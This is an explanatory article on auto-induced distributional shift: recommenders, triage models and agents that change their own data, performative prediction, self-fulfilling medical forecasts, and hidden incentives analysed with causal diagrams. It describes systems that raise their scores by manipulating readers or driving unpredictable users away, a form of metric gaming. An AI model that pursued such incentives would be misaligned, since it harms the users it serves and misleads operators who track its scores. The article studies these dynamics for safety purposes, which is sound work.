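# Auto-induced distributional shift: systems that change their own inputs

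## What it means for a system to shift its own input distribution

Auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) is a change in the data a machine learning system receives, caused by the system's own outputs or actions. The usual example is the recommender on a news site, which predicts which article each visitor will click and puts that article at the top of the page. That article also affects whether the visitor comes back and what they feel like reading next time, so the recommender partly determines the clicks it will have to predict a month later. Machine learning theory usually leaves this effect out by assuming that the system samples from a fixed source of data it cannot influence.

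### Data distributions and the assumption that they stay fixed

A data distribution describes which data turn up and how often. For the recommender, each data point pairs an input x (a visitor, with whatever the site knows about them) with a target y (the article the visitor clicks). The distribution gives a probability to every such pair, and that probability splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

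P(x) is the mix of visitors. P(y | x) is what a visitor of a given kind goes on to click.

Developers train a model on examples they have collected, then deploy it on live data. Good results in training carry over to deployment only if the live data resemble the examples. The standard way to guarantee this in theory is to assume that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every data point comes from the same distribution and no data point affects any other. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) observe in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that developers often extend this assumption to training, testing and run time, which is called the "closed-world assumption".

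Distributional shift is any departure from the training distribution, and cases are usually sorted by which factor of P(x, y) = P(x)P(y | x) changes. Covariate shift changes P(x) but not P(y | x). A vision model trained on daytime images faces covariate shift when it is used at night, because the images are darker but pedestrians are still labeled as pedestrians. Concept shift changes P(y | x), so the same input now goes with a different outcome.

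Both covariate shift and concept shift can happen to a recommender, and *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives an example of each. An outlet that publishes inflammatory material may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones. This is covariate shift, because the mix of readers changes even if no reader's taste does. The concept shift example rests on the illusory truth effect, in which people who have seen a fake story later rate it as more accurate. Krueger and colleagues infer that these readers will also be more interested in similar stories, and so will click on different things than before. The inference is plausible, but the experiments they cite measured belief, not clicks.

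Some invented numbers show why a site's operators might not notice anything wrong. Suppose a recommender always predicts that readers will click their favourite topic. If 500 readers do so 90% of the time and another 500 do so 60% of the time, the recommender is right 75% of the time. Its accuracy can rise to 85% in two ways without any change in what it predicts for each reader. One is that 400 of the less predictable readers leave, so that 510 of the remaining 600 predictions are right. The other is that everybody stays but the less predictable readers narrow their interests and click their favourite topic 80% of the time.

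The line between covariate shift and concept shift depends partly on what the designers count as input. If the site feeds each visitor's reading history into the model, a change in taste will affect x as well as the distribution of outcomes given x.

### The definition and where it came from

Krueger and colleagues define ADS as distributional shift that an algorithm's behaviour causes. They contrast it with exogenous shift, which would happen even without the learner. In their example, a crash predictor trained on summer data is used on snowy roads in winter. It may well do badly, but it did not cause the change in its data.

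*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) makes the same distinction with hospital examples, and calls shift caused by a model's own deployment "endogenous". An ageing population causes exogenous shift by changing the patients a model sees. A triage model may change when and how patients arrive without changing the medical relation between symptoms and illnesses. This is endogenous covariate shift.

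A shift is auto-induced if the data would not have changed in the same way without the system, with everything else kept the same. This is easy to judge for snowfall but harder for many other changes. Suppose the crash predictor sends out warnings about a busy motorway, and drivers respond by taking a snowy mountain road. The snow is exogenous, but the sudden increase in snow in the predictor's data is auto-induced. Deployed systems will usually face both kinds of change at once, and their operators can't observe how the data would have changed without the system.

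Krueger and colleagues refer to a change in the algorithm's "inputs" in their abstract, but their own example of concept shift concerns what readers click, which is the target, so the term has to cover both inputs and targets. The definition also doesn't require the change to benefit the system. Krueger and colleagues introduce the term with a recommender that scores better because its users have become easier to predict, but a system can also shift its data in a way that ruins its performance. In an example from the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a lender's model links Oxford shoes to repayment and sneakers to default, and the lender starts to grant loans by footwear. Soon every applicant wears Oxfords, but none of them is any more creditworthy, and the model is worthless because shoes no longer predict repayment.

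Krueger (2019) first presented the idea publicly in a talk at a workshop on safe machine learning during the ICLR conference. The abstract, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, already includes the example of a recommender that changes its users' preferences or drives them away, but it does not use the word "auto-induced". Krueger and colleagues introduced that term in their 2020 paper.

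The phenomenon is older than the term "auto-induced distributional shift". One earlier example is a model of pneumonia risk that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. The model predicted a lower risk for asthmatic patients than for others, because doctors had treated the asthmatics in the training data more aggressively. If a hospital relied on the prediction and treated asthmatics less aggressively, they would get sicker and the prediction would become false.

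### Wanted and unwanted shift

The definition of ADS does not imply that the shift is bad. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that alerts drivers to imminent collisions. If it works, drivers brake and the predicted crash does not happen. Situations that used to end in a crash no longer do, so the system has changed P(y | x), as it was installed to do. Similarly, in Fybish and Susnjak's model of hospital readmissions, a high-risk prediction leads staff to follow up with the patient, who then stays out of hospital.

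In reinforcement learning, the shift is the purpose of the method. A reinforcement learner, usually called an agent, tries actions, receives rewards, and gradually learns to choose actions that lead to more reward. Its actions determine which situations it meets next. A car that drives badly will often see walls and ditches up close, while one that drives well will mostly see open road. This difference in images is auto-induced and desirable.

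Not everyone would call this a shift. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for a change in the rules that generate the data, such as how the world responds to an action or how a camera turns a scene into an image. If an agent visits new states only because it has learned, no shift has occurred, because the rules are the same. By the same reasoning, a recommender whose readers drift would cause no shift as long as one fixed rule governs how readers respond to what they see.

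This narrower usage works well for stating exactly what a claim of robustness covers. It works less well for ADS, because anyone who monitors a deployed system sees the data and not the rules. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left side of a room 70% of the time, with a camera that shows the side correctly. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but somebody has also mirrored the camera, so the image still shows "left" 70% of the time. Two rules have changed, but the images, taken alone, look the same as before. In ADS, the data typically change while the rules stay the same.

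A translation program can shift its own inputs in an unwanted way. Suppose it translates difficult sentences poorly. Users notice, begin to write in short, plain sentences, and take their difficult texts elsewhere or give up on them. The program now receives mostly easy sentences, so its average quality rises even though it translates any given sentence no better than before, and the people with difficult texts are worse off. This fits the definition whether the program translates hard sentences badly because it cannot do better or because training has favoured bad translations that drive such sentences away, but what a developer should do about it depends heavily on which is the cause.

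Krueger and colleagues distinguish the alarm from the translator by whether the change in the data serves the goal people had for the system. The alarm changes its data in line with the goal of fewer collisions. A recommender that manipulates its readers changes its data against the goal of predicting the interests those readers already have. This distinction is right, but applying it requires knowing the goal, which can't be inferred from performance figures. A working collision alarm scores badly as a forecaster because it keeps predicting crashes that do not occur, while the translator's scores improve. Krueger and colleagues treat this as a specification problem, a gap between what the metric rewards and what the designers meant. The designers cared how the system improved its score, but the metric records only the improvement.

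### How the idea relates to performative prediction

ADS is closely related to performative prediction, which has a larger literature. In performative prediction, deploying a model changes the distribution it predicts. Fybish and Susnjak open with the example of a bank whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank therefore charges a high interest rate, and the extra cost pushes the applicant into default. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) credits Perdomo and colleagues with founding the field in 2020. Krueger's talk came a year earlier, so the two ideas seem to have developed in parallel.

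The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats performative prediction as a distribution shift that occurs in response to deploying a predictive model, which makes it a kind of auto-induced distributional shift (ADS). ADS is somewhat broader because it also includes systems that act. A robot that walks into the next room changes what its camera will record, even if there is no prediction for anyone to react to.

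The wider scope matters more as language models come to work as agents, programs that call tools, read the results and decide what to do next. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) singles out distribution shift as especially difficult for such agents because their own actions can change the environment and create feedback loops. It also lists an exogenous problem, a tool whose interface someone else has updated. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) uses "cascading" to describe how each result an agent reads changes its picture of the situation and hence the actions open to it, so one odd result can affect everything after it.

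A system can shift its own input distribution without acting on the outside world. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a model summarises passages of a book and then summarises its own summaries. Each round of training changes the model, so the summaries it produces as its own inputs differ from those it was trained on. The paper calls this auto-induced distributional shift, a term from Krueger and colleagues, and reports that it was more severe later in the book and at higher levels of summary, though it was not measured systematically.

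The two fields also ask different questions. Researchers in performative prediction look for algorithms whose models do well on the distribution those models induce. By that standard alone, the translator that has trained its users to send easy sentences is a success. Krueger and colleagues ask when a system will exploit its influence on the data to raise its score, and how to stop it where that is undesirable. They frame this as a question about incentives, where a system has an incentive for a behaviour whenever the behaviour would improve its measured performance. The fields are closer than this suggests, since the 2023 survey also covers performative power, a measure of how far a firm can steer the people its predictions concern.

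### Watching the inputs

A standard tool for handling unfamiliar data is an input anomaly detector, which compares a system's current inputs with reference data, scores how much they differ, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Hodge and colleagues count it among the methods of out-of-distribution detection, which aim to notice when a system has left the conditions its designers planned for. One of their examples is a car developed for the European market that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. The sign was there before the car arrived. If the detector flags it, the car can slow down or hand over control to a person before it acts on a misreading.

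When an unusual input arrives under ADS, the system has already produced the outputs that led to it, possibly over weeks, and some of the harm may lie in those outputs. Some of these shifts don't lead to strange-looking inputs. For example, each sentence the translator's users now send is ordinary. Does an input anomaly detector still help when the system itself caused the unusual input, or does its alarm come too late?

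## How shift arises without any incentive

A system can change its own data even if nobody designed it to and nothing in its training rewards the change. This happens when a company keeps retraining a model on data the model has influenced, or when a model trained on recordings of an expert acts alone for many steps in a row. How these changes build up determines whether a monitor on the inputs can react in time.

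### Retraining on data the model has changed

The usual response to drifting data is to retrain. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) analyzes what happens when the model itself causes the drift. Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once that model is in use. If a bank sets interest rates by predicted risk, for example, changing θ changes the mix of applicants and defaults. Ordinary machine learning theory covers the special case in which D(θ) is the same for every θ.

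Training also needs a loss ℓ(z; θ), a number that measures how badly the model does on a data point z. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data points z drawn from D(θ)

Because θ appears twice, a model can be "best" in two senses. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is measured for each model on the data that model would produce. An operator can check stability by retraining on current data and seeing whether the model changes. Optimality is harder to check, because data gathered under one model do not show how people would have responded to another. The 2023 survey *Performative Prediction*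 compares stable points to echo chambers, since the data never contradict the model even if a better one exists.

An invented example, not taken from any of these papers, makes the difference concrete. Suppose a model issues a single number θ as its forecast of some quantity, and the quantity responds to the forecast. Its mean is 0.2 + 0.5θ and its variance is 1 − 0.1θ, so a higher forecast makes the quantity larger and also slightly more regular. With squared loss, the average loss is the variance plus the square of the gap between the mean and the forecast:

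PR(θ) = (1 − 0.1θ) + (0.2 + 0.5θ − θ)²

On any fixed set of data, the forecast with the lowest squared loss is the mean. An operator who starts with a forecast of 0 observes a mean of 0.2 and therefore retrains the model to forecast 0.2. The mean then rises to 0.3, the next model forecasts 0.3, and so on.

| Forecast in use | Mean it brings about | Variance | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
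| 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.9725 |
| 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.965 | 0.9656 |
| 0.4 (stable point) | 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.6 (optimum) | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The forecast's distance from 0.4 halves with every round, and at 0.4 the forecast equals the mean, so retraining changes nothing. But a forecast of 0.6 has a lower loss, even though it is too high by 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the loss. The loss is lower because forecasting 0.6 makes the target easier to predict, with a variance 0.02 lower than at 0.4.

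Retraining would move away from 0.6 even if the operator started there. The data would show a mean of 0.5, so switching to 0.5 would appear to cut the loss from 0.95 to 0.94. But the quantity would respond to the switch, and the actual loss would be 0.9525. Further rounds would lead back to 0.4, each raising the actual loss despite appearing beforehand to lower it.

The 2023 survey separates two ways to lower performative risk, learning and steering. Learning means fitting the current data better, and steering means changing the data so that it is easier to predict. Starting from the stable point, a change from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the loss on the current data by 0.04, but the data then shifts in response, which lowers the loss by 0.05. Plain retraining compares models only on the current data, so it doesn't account for that 0.05 reduction.

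This example thus has an incentive to steer, but the incentive doesn't move the data. If the variance stayed at 1 whatever the forecast, the optimum would also be 0.4. Retraining would still raise the mean from 0.2 to 0.4 along the same path, even though no step of the procedure accounts for the forecast's influence.

### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues give a condition under which retraining must reach a stable point. It involves three quantities:

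- ε, the sensitivity, measures how strongly the data respond to the model. If the parameters move by one unit, the distribution moves by at most ε. The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which one would have to shift data points to turn one distribution into the other.
- β, the smoothness, limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change when a data point or the parameters change. The gradient is the direction and strength with which a data point pulls on the parameters in training.
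- γ, the strong convexity, measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point. If γ is large, even a small move away from the best parameters is costly.

Retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. If two models' parameters are a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most εd, so the average gradient differs by at most βεd. Because the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, this difference moves its lowest point by at most βεd/γ. One round of retraining therefore leaves the models at most (εβ/γ)d apart. When ε < γ/β, the factor εβ/γ is below 1, so each round brings the models closer together and retraining converges to the same point from any starting point.

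In the invented example, β and γ are both 2, and ε is about 0.5 because the mean moves by half a unit for each unit change in the forecast and the change in variance adds very little. The factor is therefore 0.5, which matches the halving in the table. If the quantity responded three times as strongly, with a mean of 0.2 + 1.5θ, the factor would be 1.5 and the forecasts would grow without limit, starting with 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.95 and 1.625.

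Perdomo and colleagues show that if any one of the three assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. In their simplest case, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so the retrained forecast jumps between 1 and 0 forever. Their guarantee for finite samples requires a stricter condition, ε below γ/(2β), and ensures only that the model ends up near the stable point.

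A stable point can still be a good place to end up. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it lies within 2Lε/γ of the optimum, where L is the steepest rate at which the loss can change as a data point changes. So if the data respond weakly, a team that simply keeps retraining loses little. (With squared loss, L is finite only if the outcomes stay within a limited range.)

It is less clear how much reassurance this gives in practice. The theorem does not cover neural networks, because their loss is not convex. Its condition also depends on ε, which an operator can rarely measure without deploying several models and watching how people respond. Perdomo and colleagues' simulation starts from a real dataset of borrowers, but they had to assume how the borrowers respond, using a rule in which each applicant adjusts features such as the number of open credit lines in proportion to the model's weights.

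The framework also assumes that D(θ) has no memory, so deploying the same model twice gives the same data. Real loops often do. Fybish and Susnjak describe lending models whose later training data include only approved loans, so the bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. They also describe loops in which a group shrinks with each round of training and may vanish from the data. Redeploying the original model would not restore that group.

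### Predictions that defeat or confirm themselves

A self-negating prediction makes its own outcome less likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* gives the example of a navigation system that recommends a quick side road to people leaving a concert. So many of them take the road that it is no longer quick. A self-fulfilling prediction makes its own outcome more likely, as when a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a high interest rate that pushes the borrower into default.

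The pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk would have been self-negating. The plan was to treat low-risk patients at home and admit high-risk patients to hospital, but asthmatics had a low death rate partly because they were treated aggressively. Caruana (2017) gives another reason, that asthmatics tend to seek help sooner. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) points out that such a model estimates risk under current care, not the risk to a patient who receives less.

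Nobody observed the harm. According to Caruana, developers noticed the pattern because a rule-based model trained on the same data had learned it too, in rules that people could read. They judged the more accurate neural network too risky for real patients. Some invented numbers illustrate what might have happened if a hospital had used the network. Suppose 5% of asthmatics die if admitted and 20% die if sent home, and the hospital admits everyone whose predicted risk is above 10%. The model predicts 5% for asthmatics, so the hospital sends them home and 20% die. The retrained model predicts 20%, so the hospital admits them and 5% die, and the next model predicts 5% again.

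The same endless alternation occurs in Perdomo and colleagues' simplest case, for the same reason. Near the 10% threshold, a tiny change in the forecast flips the treatment, so no finite ε limits the response. Each new model fits the latest data well but becomes wrong once the hospital uses it.

The forecast is off by 15 percentage points in both phases of this cycle, so they look equally bad to anyone who tracks accuracy. The error comes from patients dying for lack of treatment in one phase and from the treatment working in the other. To tell the phases apart, one has to know how the hospital responded to the forecast.

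Self-fulfilling predictions are harder to detect. They arise when doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor outlook, because the treatment is scarce or seems futile. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical case of radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. Because radiotherapy has side effects, a hospital gives it only to the patients a model predicts will live longest, who in practice are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats the patients who benefit least and withholds treatment from those who would have benefited.

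The usual check after deployment would not reveal this. It measures discrimination, the ability to rank patients correctly, often with the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor received a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. As an invented example, suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive that long with radiotherapy and 20% without. The AUC is 0.60 while the hospital treats everyone, and it rises to about 0.71 after the hospital stops treating fast-growing tumours. The model's ranking looks better because the patients it ranked low are dying more often.

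van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this is not a freak case. Suppose a hospital that used to treat everyone begins to treat only patients with a good forecast, and the treatment helps every kind of patient at least somewhat. Then the AUC will not fall, however good or bad the model was beforehand, and the patients who lose their treatment do worse. The proof assumes a single yes-or-no feature and a previous policy that treated all patients alike, so it says little about how often this happens in real hospitals. It is enough to show that a steady or rising AUC does not establish that a deployment is safe. A falling AUC can even be good news. If a hospital that used to treat nobody begins to give a helpful treatment to its high-risk patients, the patients whom the model ranked as worst off improve, and its ranking gets less accurate.

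Calibration, another common check, compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. It would catch the radiotherapy model's error, at least for a while, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survive once they lose their treatment. However, van Amsterdam and colleagues note that medical researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination. They also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because if the same forecasts match the outcomes in both periods, using the model did not change the outcomes.

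Retraining would remove even this warning sign. The retrained model predicts 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, the hospital keeps withholding radiotherapy, and 20% survive. The new model is calibrated, discriminates well, and is performatively stable. The 40% survival under the old policy appears only in records from before deployment, and a team that retrains on recent data might well leave those out.

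*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar danger with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a hospital refuses ECMO to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%, including people who have had stem-cell transplants, their survival may get worse because they never receive it. ECMO may also improve enough over the years to help these patients, but no one at the hospital would notice.

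Some self-fulfilling predictions of death affect only how the patient dies, because the patient would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls these predictions "operative" and those that change the outcome "transformative". The hospital's records look the same in both cases, with a forecast of death, a decision not to treat, and a death. The hospital therefore cannot work out from these records how many of the patients it could have saved.

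### Forecasts that stay valid after people respond

The asthma example suggests that a forecast that changes behaviour may be unable to come true. The 2023 survey traces this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because a published forecast changes what people do. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a correct public forecast exists as long as the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. Simon's argument can be shown on a square with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side, both from 0 to 1. A continuous response is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

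That argument proves that a correct forecast exists but doesn't provide a way to find it, and it fails when the response jumps at a threshold. Such thresholds are common. School counsellors, for instance, often give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a fixed cutoff. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a learner can always find valid forecasts efficiently, however abruptly outcomes respond to them, as long as the outcomes lie in a bounded range and the forecasts don't influence the features they are based on. "Valid" here means that predictions match outcomes on average, both overall and within each of a chosen collection of subgroups.

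The proof uses algorithms designed for a hostile opponent. In each round the algorithm commits to a forecasting rule, and the opponent may pick the outcome after seeing the forecast. Some algorithms' errors still cancel out over many rounds. One of them, K29, weighs its past errors on similar cases and looks for a forecast at which they balance. People who react to a forecast are no harder to handle than a hostile opponent, so Perdomo runs such an algorithm for n rounds, keeps all n rules, and forecasts each new case with a rule picked at random. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

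The invented hospital shows why the randomness is essential. No single forecast for asthmatics is correct, since a forecast of 10% or less leads to 20% deaths and a higher one leads to 5%. Suppose instead that the model gives a random third of them a forecast just below 10% and the rest a forecast just above it. The third with the lower forecast go home, and 20% of them die. The others stay, and 5% of them die. The overall death rate is 10%, as forecast. An auditor who separated the two groups would see the difference, but Perdomo's guarantee treats almost identical forecasts as the same.

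This forecast is valid but predicts poorly. If the model gave every asthmatic a forecast just above 10%, the hospital would admit them all and 5% would die instead of 10%. The model would overstate the risk, but its average squared error would fall from 0.09 to about 0.05. Perdomo makes the same point with an example in which the outcome's probability is always 0.01 closer to one half than the forecast. The valid forecast stays near one half and explains none of the variation in outcomes. Its squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible for a valid forecast, while forecasting 0 or 1 would reduce the error to 0.01.

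He concludes that methods that aim for calibration naturally lead to stable points rather than optimal ones. For yes-or-no outcomes and squared loss, he proves that valid forecasts of this kind are performatively stable. So Morgenstern was wrong that forecasts of social events cannot be accurate, but their accuracy is weak evidence that they are desirable.

### Errors that compound from one step to the next

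A model can also shift its inputs within a single run, without retraining. The standard case is imitation learning, in which a model learns to act by copying an expert. For a self-driving car, each training example pairs a camera image with a human driver's action. Suppose the trained model steers slightly too far to the left. The next image shows the road from a position the human driver never took, so the training data contain no example of what to do there. The model is now more likely to make another error, which takes the car further from the positions in the training data.

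A model trained to imitate an expert causes covariate shift when it puts itself in situations that the expert avoided. An operator who tests the model on held-out recordings of the expert might measure an error rate of 1%, which would be correct for the expert's situations but badly misleading for the model's own.

Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that in the worst case the damage grows with the square of the length of the run. The argument is short. Say that the model errs with probability p at each step while it is still in familiar situations. By step t, the probability that it has already made an error is at most tp. Assume the worst, that after one error it never gets back and every later step counts as a mistake. The expected number of bad steps in a run of T steps is then at most

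p + 2p + 3p + … + Tp = pT(T + 1)/2

If errors did not affect later steps, the expected number of errors would be pT. Ross and Bagnell's bound is T²p, about twice the sum above, because they assume only that the error rate averages p over the run. All the risk could then fall on the first step, where an error would make every later step wrong too.

With a 1% error rate per step and no recovery, a run of 100 steps spends about 37 steps off course on average. If errors did not compound, the average would be one. The number of off-course steps grows roughly quadratically while runs are short, from about 0.53 in 10 steps to about 1.97 in 20. Growth slows in longer runs because the number of off-course steps cannot exceed the length of the run. In a run of 1,000 steps, about 900 are off course.

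This result depends mostly on the assumption that the model never recovers. If it had a 20% chance of getting back on course at each step, fewer than five of the 100 steps would be off course, and the number would grow only in proportion to the length of the run. Whether a model can recover depends partly on its training data. A flawless driver provides no examples of how to return from the edge of the road, so their recordings may in this respect be worse training data than those of a driver who sometimes drifts and corrects.

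The drifting car is also a much easier case for an input monitor than the hospital. Its camera images look less and less like the training data within seconds, so an alarm has to be fast. At the hospital, every patient who arrives looks normal, and the change shows up months later in who survives.

Errors can compound in the same way when a model takes its own output as input, which may be why the book-summarising model's shift was worse at higher levels of summary.

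Retraining on the car's logs doesn't solve the problem by itself. The logs include the situations the car got into, but the actions they record are the car's own. Unless an expert labeled those situations with what the car should have done, the next model would learn to keep drifting once it started to drift off the road.

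## When a system has an incentive to change its inputs

A system can influence its inputs without gaining from it, as the drifting car does. It can also have an incentive to shift its inputs but never learn to do so. In the invented forecast example, retraining kept the forecast at 0.4 although 0.6 had a lower loss. Krueger and colleagues are mainly concerned with systems that gain from shifting their data and have learned to do so.

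### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued

They keep these cases apart with four terms:

- An incentive for a behaviour is **present** to the extent that the behaviour would raise measured performance.
- It is **hidden** from a learner if the learner would not learn the behaviour, beyond chance, even with ample capacity and training.
- It is **revealed** if the learner would learn the behaviour under those conditions.
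- A learner **pursues** the incentive if it actually performs the behaviour.

An invented recommender can illustrate all four. It earns a point whenever a reader clicks the article it puts on top. A reader with unpredictable tastes arrives, and the recommender can show a safe article, which this reader clicks 60% of the time, or an off-putting one, which they click 40% of the time. After the safe article the same reader comes back and clicks the top article 60% of the time. After the off-putting one they never return, and the next visitor is a predictable reader who clicks 90% of the time. The expected points depend on how much the second visit counts:

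| Weight on the second visit | Safe article | Off-putting article |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.30 |

If the site's owners count clicks over both visits, driving the reader away scores 0.1 points more, so the incentive to do it exists. A myopic learner, which trains only on the immediate result of each output, compares 0.6 with 0.4 and learns to show the safe article. More data would only make it choose that article more reliably, so the incentive stays hidden. Training that weights both visits equally reveals the incentive. Giving the second visit half weight does not, because the off-putting article scores higher only when the second visit counts for more than two thirds as much as the first.

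Even a learner that trains on both visits may not act on the incentive, because clicks vary randomly by much more than the 0.1 gap between the two articles' totals. A learner that estimated these totals from 20 trials of each article would rank them wrongly about three times in ten, and it would take over 300 trials of each for the gap to reach twice its standard error. Krueger and colleagues note that it may also be too hard to predict which articles drive which readers away, or that another incentive may be stronger, such as changing the interests of the readers who stay.

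An operator who sees no sign that the recommender drives readers away therefore can't tell whether the incentive is hidden or the learner hasn't found it yet. A bigger model or a longer training run could help the learner find an incentive it had missed, but could not reveal a hidden one. This is why Krueger and colleagues built very simple test environments, in which they could be confident that a learner would pursue any incentive its training revealed.

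Whether the system has an incentive to drive the reader away also depends on which score is used. The owners' score contains that incentive, which is only hidden from the myopic learner, but the score that trains the learner stops at the current click and so doesn't contain it. Krueger and colleagues use both descriptions, and at one point write that myopic learners have no incentive to cause distributional shift. "Hidden" is more useful to an operator because the owners' score still rewards the behaviour. If somebody later chose between several trained versions by their monthly clicks, that choice could favour whichever version drove the most unpredictable readers away. Krueger and colleagues warn that hiding incentives this way is potentially brittle when practitioners don't know what is hiding them.

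### Finding incentives in a diagram

Some incentives can be found before a system is trained. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this with causal influence diagrams, which have three kinds of node. Decision nodes stand for the system's choices, utility nodes for its objectives, and the remaining nodes for everything else, including chance events. An arrow means that one node directly influences another, and an arrow into a decision node shows what the system can observe when it decides. The arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a utility node.

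The diagrams can show where a system has an instrumental control incentive, meaning that it can affect its objective by influencing some variable X. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain the definition by imagining two copies of the decision. One copy influences the world only through X, and the other influences it in every other way. The incentive exists if changing the X copy alone would change the expected objective, whichever optimal policy the system follows:

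E[U(X_d) | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

U is the objective, and U(X_d) is what the objective would be if X took the value it has under another decision d.

This is narrower than asking what the system would benefit from controlling. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that a chess program would always benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, even if it had no way to make that happen. A list of everything that would benefit the program would therefore include things that don't influence how it plays.

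Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to an objective. If there is no such chain, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the objective, so the decision cannot affect the objective through X. If there is one, probabilities and payoffs can always be chosen so that the decision's influence on X matters to the objective.

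The invented recommender has the following arrows:

- first reader → first article
- first reader and first article → first click
- first reader and first article → second reader
- second reader → second article
- second reader and second article → second click

The first article is the decision, and the two clicks are the objectives. The second article is also a decision, but the test allows only one. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways around this. One can either assume that later decisions follow a fixed rule or treat the whole policy as a single decision. If a fixed rule chooses the second article, the chain first article → second reader → second click passes the test, so the recommender may have an incentive to control who makes the second visit. The first reader's tastes affect both clicks, but no arrow leads to them from the decision, so the recommender can't have an incentive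 to control them. If the objective is the first click alone, no chain leads from the second reader to an objective, and the incentive disappears.

A theorem in *MONA* (2025) generalises this to longer sequences. At each step, an ordinary reinforcement learner has a control incentive over every later state and reward. An agent trained only on the immediate reward and an approval signal for each action has a control incentive only over the state and rewards that the action directly produces. Even a myopic recommender like this may have an incentive to control readers' moods, because a headline can anger readers and affect whether they click within a single step.

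The test does not measure whether the behaviour as a whole raises the score. With both visits at full weight, the best decision is the off-putting article, worth 1.3. Switching only its effect on the second reader to that of the safe article would lower the total to 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the second reader. With the second visit at half weight, the best decision is the safe article, worth 0.9, but switching only its effect on the second reader to that of the off-putting article would raise the total to 1.05. The control incentive is still there, although the recommender does best by driving nobody away. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to drive the reader away is absent at half weight, because showing the off-putting article would lower the score from 0.9 to 0.85.

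A chain in the diagram therefore shows only that an incentive may exist. If all readers were equally predictable, the chain would still be there, but the recommender would gain nothing by influencing the second reader. Everitt, Carey and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams can't compare the strength of different incentives. The absence of a chain rules the incentive out, but only if the diagram is right. A team that mistakenly believed readers' loyalty was fixed would leave out the arrow from the first article to the second reader and conclude that the incentive didn't exist.

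The single-decision test can also mislead when several learners interact. Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of a learner with two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that scores each action by the reward it predicts will follow. The actor's only objective is the critic's score, which its action affects directly, not through any later state. But the critic gives high scores to actions that lead to rewarding states, so the actor behaves as if it were trying to reach them. Similarly, a recommender that chose each article to maximise another model's estimate of a reader's clicks over the coming year would have a myopic objective but behave as if it were planning for the whole year.

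### Indifference and preservation

Krueger and colleagues think it is often better for a system to have no incentive to change people's preferences than to have an incentive to preserve them. People sometimes change their minds for good reasons, such as a sound argument or new evidence, and a system should not prevent this. A recommender might do so if designers, worried that it would change its readers' tastes, trained it to keep those tastes as they are.

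The diagrams help to explain why. To preserve preferences, the objective has to depend on them, for instance by penalizing any change. This adds an arrow from the reader's preferences to the objective. Articles already influence preferences, so there is now a path from articles through preferences to the objective, which gives the preserving recommender an incentive to control what its readers like. Suppose a friend gets a reader interested in gardening. A recommender penalized for every change in taste would benefit from hiding gardening articles until the interest fades, while an indifferent one would show them once the reader began to click on them.

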